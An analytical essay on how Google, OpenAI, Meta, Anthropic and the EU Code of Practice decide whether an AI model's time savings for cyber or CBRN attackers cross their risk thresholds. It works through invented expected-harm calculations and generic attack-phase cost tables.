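Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (February 2025) was unusually clear about savings. It set its critical level for help with major cyberattacks at "overall cost/resource reductions of an order of magnitude or more". Halving the time falls far short of that tenfold reduction. Because the reduction had to be overall, even a model that did 80% of the work for free would have cut the total cost only fivefold and missed the threshold.

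Google counted cost because cheaper attacks might become much more frequent. It also had a second cyber threshold, for models that could "drastically reduce the cost" of complete attacks on poorly protected organisations. Google acknowledged that people with limited expertise could already carry out such attacks, so this threshold counted savings even when a model gave attackers no new capability.

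The same document set a different threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A model met it only if it gave someone with few resources a "substantial increase in ability to cause a mass casualty event". On an ordinary reading, a person who would have succeeded anyway has gained speed but not ability, so the half-time case wouldn't count.

Google replaced these definitions in September 2025, explaining that it had sharpened them to pick out the most critical threats (Google DeepMind, 2025). The newest version as of late September 2026 was Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April (Rijo, 2026, *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*). The cyber and CBRN thresholds now both depend on whether a model's help would lead to "additional expected harm at severe scale".

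Expected harm is likelihood multiplied by severity, so a time saving can count under either threshold if it leads to enough extra attacks. The saving no longer has to reach a minimum factor, so halving the time might be enough, but even a tenfold saving might not count if few extra attacks follow.

Suppose a biological attack that would kill a million people has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year (both figures are invented). The expected toll is then 1,000 deaths a year. If a model halves the work and 5% more attackers finish, as in the earlier example of very patient people, the expected toll rises by 50 deaths a year. If the same time saving leads 75% more to finish, as in the example of impatient people, the toll rises by 750.

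An outsider can't tell whether either number would cross Google's threshold. In the 2026 version of its framework, Google also added a lower CBRN tier for attacks that could cause "significant but not severe harm". In a commentary titled *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a member of the research organisation GovAI complains that Google doesn't explain where significant harm ends and severe harm begins.

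Google has also changed the baseline. The 2025 version compared a model's effect on the cost of major cyberattacks with what attackers could do using 2024 AI tools. The baseline is now no generative AI at all. If a job takes 100 hours without AI, 40 with 2024 tools and 8 with a new model, the speedup is fivefold against the old baseline and 12.5-fold against the new one. The new baseline also includes small savings that accumulate over successive models. Four models that each cut the remaining time by a fifth would together reduce it to 41% of the original.

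Google may still discount those accumulated savings when it decides whether to release a model. It can release a model that has crossed a threshold if it judges the remaining risk acceptable, and it considers what other public models can do when making that judgment. If a rival's poorly protected model already saves attackers as much time, Google reasons that its own release probably adds little risk.

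### A verdict on saved time

Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) applies the expected-harm definition. Google asked the model open-ended CBRN questions and found its answers generally accurate, but short on detail and no more novel than what was already on the web. It described the uplift as "concentrated in time-saving" and judged it insufficient to cause additional expected harm at severe scale.

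In a separate exercise, experts worked through attack scenarios stage by stage and compared the model's help with a short summary of what the internet alone would provide. In biology, chemistry and radiology, they found that the model helped largely by saving time, if it helped at all, because it summarised public information. Outside testers of the model's chemical and biological knowledge reported that it might save time for technically trained users, but that it gave people with less training little help and sometimes hindered them.

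Google's conclusion is plausible for beginners. Someone who reads faster but still lacks the details will get stuck in the lab. And in the earlier example of a 10-month project where people quit at an even rate, much faster planning raised the number of finishers by only 4%.

The argument is less convincing for trained people, who can fill in missing details themselves. According to the outside testers, they were also the ones who saved time. Google's threshold covers actors with low to medium resources, which could include a biology PhD with little money. Righetti estimated that experts account for a significant part of today's risk. Google may have considered such people, but it doesn't estimate how many more of them would finish. It also calls its estimates of harm "highly uncertain" because there is little historical data.

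Google also cites preliminary results from the Active Site trial, in which participants had access to an earlier Gemini model, as part of its evidence that Gemini 3 Pro would not provide dangerous uplift. It doesn't discuss how long participants took.

The new definition made a practical difference. An earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, had reached Google's CBRN alert threshold, a warning line below the critical level, and for a time Google couldn't rule out that it had reached the critical level too. Gemini 3 Pro did better on one set of biology questions and about as well on another, but it didn't reach even the alert threshold under the new definition. Google says the new definition is better calibrated to real-world harm. That may be right, but measuring expected harm requires a defensible estimate of how saved time affects the number of attacks, and Google hasn't published one.

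In cybersecurity, Google explicitly counts savings by using its tests to estimate how far a model would reduce the average cost of a major attack. But the tests record only whether the model solves a challenge, so experts have to judge how that would affect the cost. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard challenges based on individual bottleneck tasks, up from 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models, but completed none of 13 newer challenges that simulate a whole attack. Google concluded that the model had reached the cyber alert threshold but not the critical level. It came to the same conclusion about the next model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to the model card reproduced by ConductAtlas.

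Neither set of challenges measures saved time well. Google gave the model between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge and counted the challenge as solved if any attempt worked, so a score doesn't show how long an attacker would wait for a success. On the whole-attack challenges, a model that completed six of seven stages would score zero, even if a person could finish the remaining stage in an hour.

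### Automation, contribution and help

OpenAI's cyber thresholds depend on how much of the work a model can do by itself. SC Media's *OpenAI lays out its plan for major advances in AI cybersecurity features* says the "High" level covers models that could help scale up operations by automating them from end to end, or could automate the discovery and exploitation of significant flaws. A model that halved an attacker's work would not reach this level if a person still had to do the other half. But a model that let one person run a hundred familiar attacks at once could reach it, even if each attack was no more likely to succeed. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI doesn't deploy a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At the next level, "Critical", it also requires safeguards during development.

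OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, announced the first Critical model. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them "without a person guiding each step". Skilled teams could already do this, so Astra mainly saves them labour, but it would give a beginner a new ability. OpenAI's definition of Critical covers both cases. The definition may change, since Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework.

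Meta has moved towards counting more kinds of help. Its first framework, from 2025, reserved the highest threshold for models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, which by definition excludes a model that only halves the time needed. The test in the second version, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, is whether a model would "substantially contribute" to such a scenario, and halving the time could qualify. Meta's scenarios also distinguish between high-skill and low-skill attackers, so Meta could judge the same saving differently depending on who benefits.

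The Frontier Model Forum found that companies were converging on uplift to non-experts as their threshold for biology. Anthropic's 2025 policy, for example, set a CBRN threshold at the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree. This doesn't exclude time savings, because a model can significantly help someone who would eventually have succeeded without it. But the threshold covers only people with basic training, so time saved by specialists doesn't count.

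The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, describes risk more broadly. Its listed risks include significantly lowering the barriers to entry for attackers. Months of tedious work are a barrier for someone who would give up without help, but the Code doesn't specify whether time alone counts as one.

| Threshold | What it depends on | Half the time, same final success |
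|---|---|---|
| Google, major cyberattacks, 2025 | Cost cut by "an order of magnitude or more" | Doesn't count |
| Google, CBRN, 2025 | "Ability to cause a mass casualty event" | Probably doesn't count |
| Google, cyber and CBRN, 2026 | "Additional expected harm at severe scale" | Counts if enough extra attacks follow |
| OpenAI, High cyber level | Automated attacks, or automated discovery and exploitation of flaws | Doesn't count unless the model does the work itself |
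| Meta, 2025 | "Uniquely enable" | Doesn't count |
| Meta, version 2 | "Substantially contribute" | Could count |
| Anthropic, CBRN, 2025 | Significant help for people with basic training | Could count for novices |
| EU Code of Practice | Significantly lower barriers to entry | Could count |

### Productivity without new capability

Companies have also had to interpret time savings when reporting on real attackers. In January 2025, Google's threat intelligence group reported that government-backed hackers who used Gemini were becoming more productive but hadn't yet developed novel capabilities. That October, OpenAI similarly reported that attackers were adding AI to their established methods to work faster and had gained no new offensive capability from its models.

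Many people found this reassuring, with some reason. Existing defences still work against a familiar attack that a model helped to write, while a new kind of attack might get past all of them and put previously safe systems at risk. It also seemed likely that attackers who were only doing their usual work faster would have done most of it anyway.

The harm from familiar attacks can grow faster than their number. Suppose a security team can handle 10 break-ins a week and normally faces 8. If the number doubles to 16, the team leaves 6 a week unhandled instead of none.

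The phrase "no new capability" is ambiguous because a method may be familiar to hackers in general but new to the person using it. Investigators can compare an attack with known techniques, but they can't tell whether the attacker would have quit without a chatbot.

This matters less for the government-backed groups in Google's report. Their members are mostly professionals paid to continue, so a model is unlikely to change how many give up, though it may let them attack more targets. For amateurs, the forum research by Hughes and colleagues partly supports the reassuring view, because beginners complained that they couldn't get useful results.

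The reports soon became less reassuring. In November 2025, Google's group described malware that queried language models while running, and said attackers were no longer using AI only for productivity. Some of that malware was still experimental. By 2026, Google's researchers thought AI might be making publicly known flaws easier to exploit, and GreyNoise had recorded AI agents carrying out a large campaign. OpenAI's finding from October 2025 is now a poor guide to its newest model, Astra, which it has judged capable of finding and exploiting unknown flaws without step-by-step guidance. OpenAI based that judgement on its own assessment, which doesn't show that criminals have used Astra in this way.

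### From hours saved to expected harm

Quantitative risk models can make the effect of saved time explicit. In cyber work that builds on the framework by Rodriguez and colleagues, Google took more than ten of the highest-impact attacks of the previous 15 years and divided each into seven phases. For each attack, one or two experts estimated the cost of every phase. Google then estimated what proportion of the phase AI could foreseeably automate.

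Google's report doesn't include the estimates themselves, so the figures in this example are invented. An attack takes a group 1,000 hours without AI.

| Phase | Hours without AI | Share automated | Hours left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 200 | 50% | 100 |
| Weaponization | 400 | 60% | 160 |
| Delivery | 50 | 40% | 30 |
| Exploitation | 100 | 50% | 50 |
| Installation | 50 | 40% | 30 |
| Command and control | 50 | 20% | 40 |
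| Actions on objectives | 150 | 40% | 90 |
| Total | 1,000 | 50% | 500 |

This is the half-time case, and it would not have counted under Google's 2025 rule. A tenfold reduction would have meant cutting the total to 100 hours, and even if AI had taken over the first two phases completely, 400 would have remained.

The next step is to turn hours into attacks. SaferAI, a French non-profit, developed the cyber risk models described earlier, which combine the number of attackers, the attempts each makes, the chance of success and the damage. Suppose 20 groups each have 2,000 hours a year, one attempt in ten succeeds, and a success causes $50 million of damage. Without AI, each group makes two attempts a year:

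20 groups × 2 attempts × 0.1 × $50 million = $200 million a year

With AI, each has time for four:

20 groups × 4 attempts × 0.1 × $50 million = $400 million a year

The model has added $200 million a year in expected damage without making any attempt more likely to succeed. If the lower cost also attracts five new groups, the total reaches $500 million. If the original groups use some of the time they save for other things and make only three attempts each, the total is $300 million.

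Almost every number in such a calculation is a judgement. If AI could automate only 30% of weaponization instead of the estimated 60%, an attack would take 620 hours, each group could make about 3.2 attempts, and the added damage would fall by nearly two-fifths, from $200 million to about $123 million. The number of groups is uncertain because some never get caught, and damage estimates depend heavily on a few very large attacks. It is also a guess that groups will use the hours they save to carry out more attacks.

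SaferAI's risk models have the same weakness. Their measurements of AI capability are scores on cybersecurity benchmarks. Human experts, and language models acting as experts, used those scores to estimate how AI would change the number of attackers, their attempts and their chances of success. SaferAI then ran simulations that carried the uncertainty in each estimate through to the final result, but simulations can't correct a mistake that all the estimates share.

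Trials could replace some of the guesses in these models with measurements. RAND's hacking trial, for example, measured speed-ups of 2.2 and 1.4 times, although neither was statistically significant. Records of repeated attacks by the same group could help show whether faster attackers make more attempts.

Even a rough model lets readers test its assumptions, which a general verdict that a saving is "insufficient" does not. A reader who thinks faster groups would make three attempts a year instead of four can change that number and see how much it affects the result.

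### The objection that every tool saves time

Any useful tool saves its users time, including users who want to hurt people. With a search engine, a would-be poisoner can find in minutes what might once have taken days in a library. Translation software, online shops and spreadsheets help attackers too. If any saving were enough to cross a threshold, search engines would have crossed it decades ago and every competent chatbot would cross it now, so a company could not use the threshold to decide which models need stronger safeguards.

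A model that crosses a risk threshold needs security measures and restrictions on its use. If the threshold counts time and cost savings too readily, those restrictions can hinder legitimate work by biologists and security staff. Defenders also save time with the same tools. Google gives this as a reason not to recommend even stricter security for models that reach its cyber threshold, since automated defences could offset some of the help to attackers.

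A threshold can avoid counting every time-saving tool by requiring a minimum saving, such as the tenfold one Google set in 2025. A search engine would fail that test if reading took up only a tenth of a project, because even instant reading would save no more than 10% of the total time. The rule is clear and easy to apply, but the size of a saving is a poor guide to the harm it does. Under the constant-rate formula, making a 12-month task ten times faster, which the rule would count, raises the number of finishers by only 9% among people with ten years' patience. Halving the length of the same task, which the rule would ignore, raises the number by 75% among people with two months' patience.

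A company could instead count savings only at the stages that hold attackers back. In *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum advises developers to look for bottlenecks and to find the critical stages where AI help would be "necessary or significantly advantageous". This excludes many everyday conveniences, but the bottleneck can move. If AI took over the whole weaponization phase in the invented attack, the total would fall to 600 hours, and reconnaissance would become the longest phase. A company that still tested only for help with weaponization would then miss large savings in reconnaissance.

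Google currently counts savings only when they lead to severe harm. It compares against a world without generative AI, where attackers already have search engines, so savings from search engines don't count. Even large savings in ordinary phishing wouldn't count unless they contributed to high-impact attacks. This fits the purpose of a threshold better than a fixed factor does, because a modest saving can count when an attack could be catastrophic.

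It also gives the company the most discretion. The GovAI commentary criticises Google's framework for relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability, and Google accepts that its assessments will often be partly subjective. Outsiders could check a verdict like the one on Gemini 3 Pro if Google published its estimates of how much time the model saved and how many more people would finish as a result, and said how much expected harm it regards as severe.
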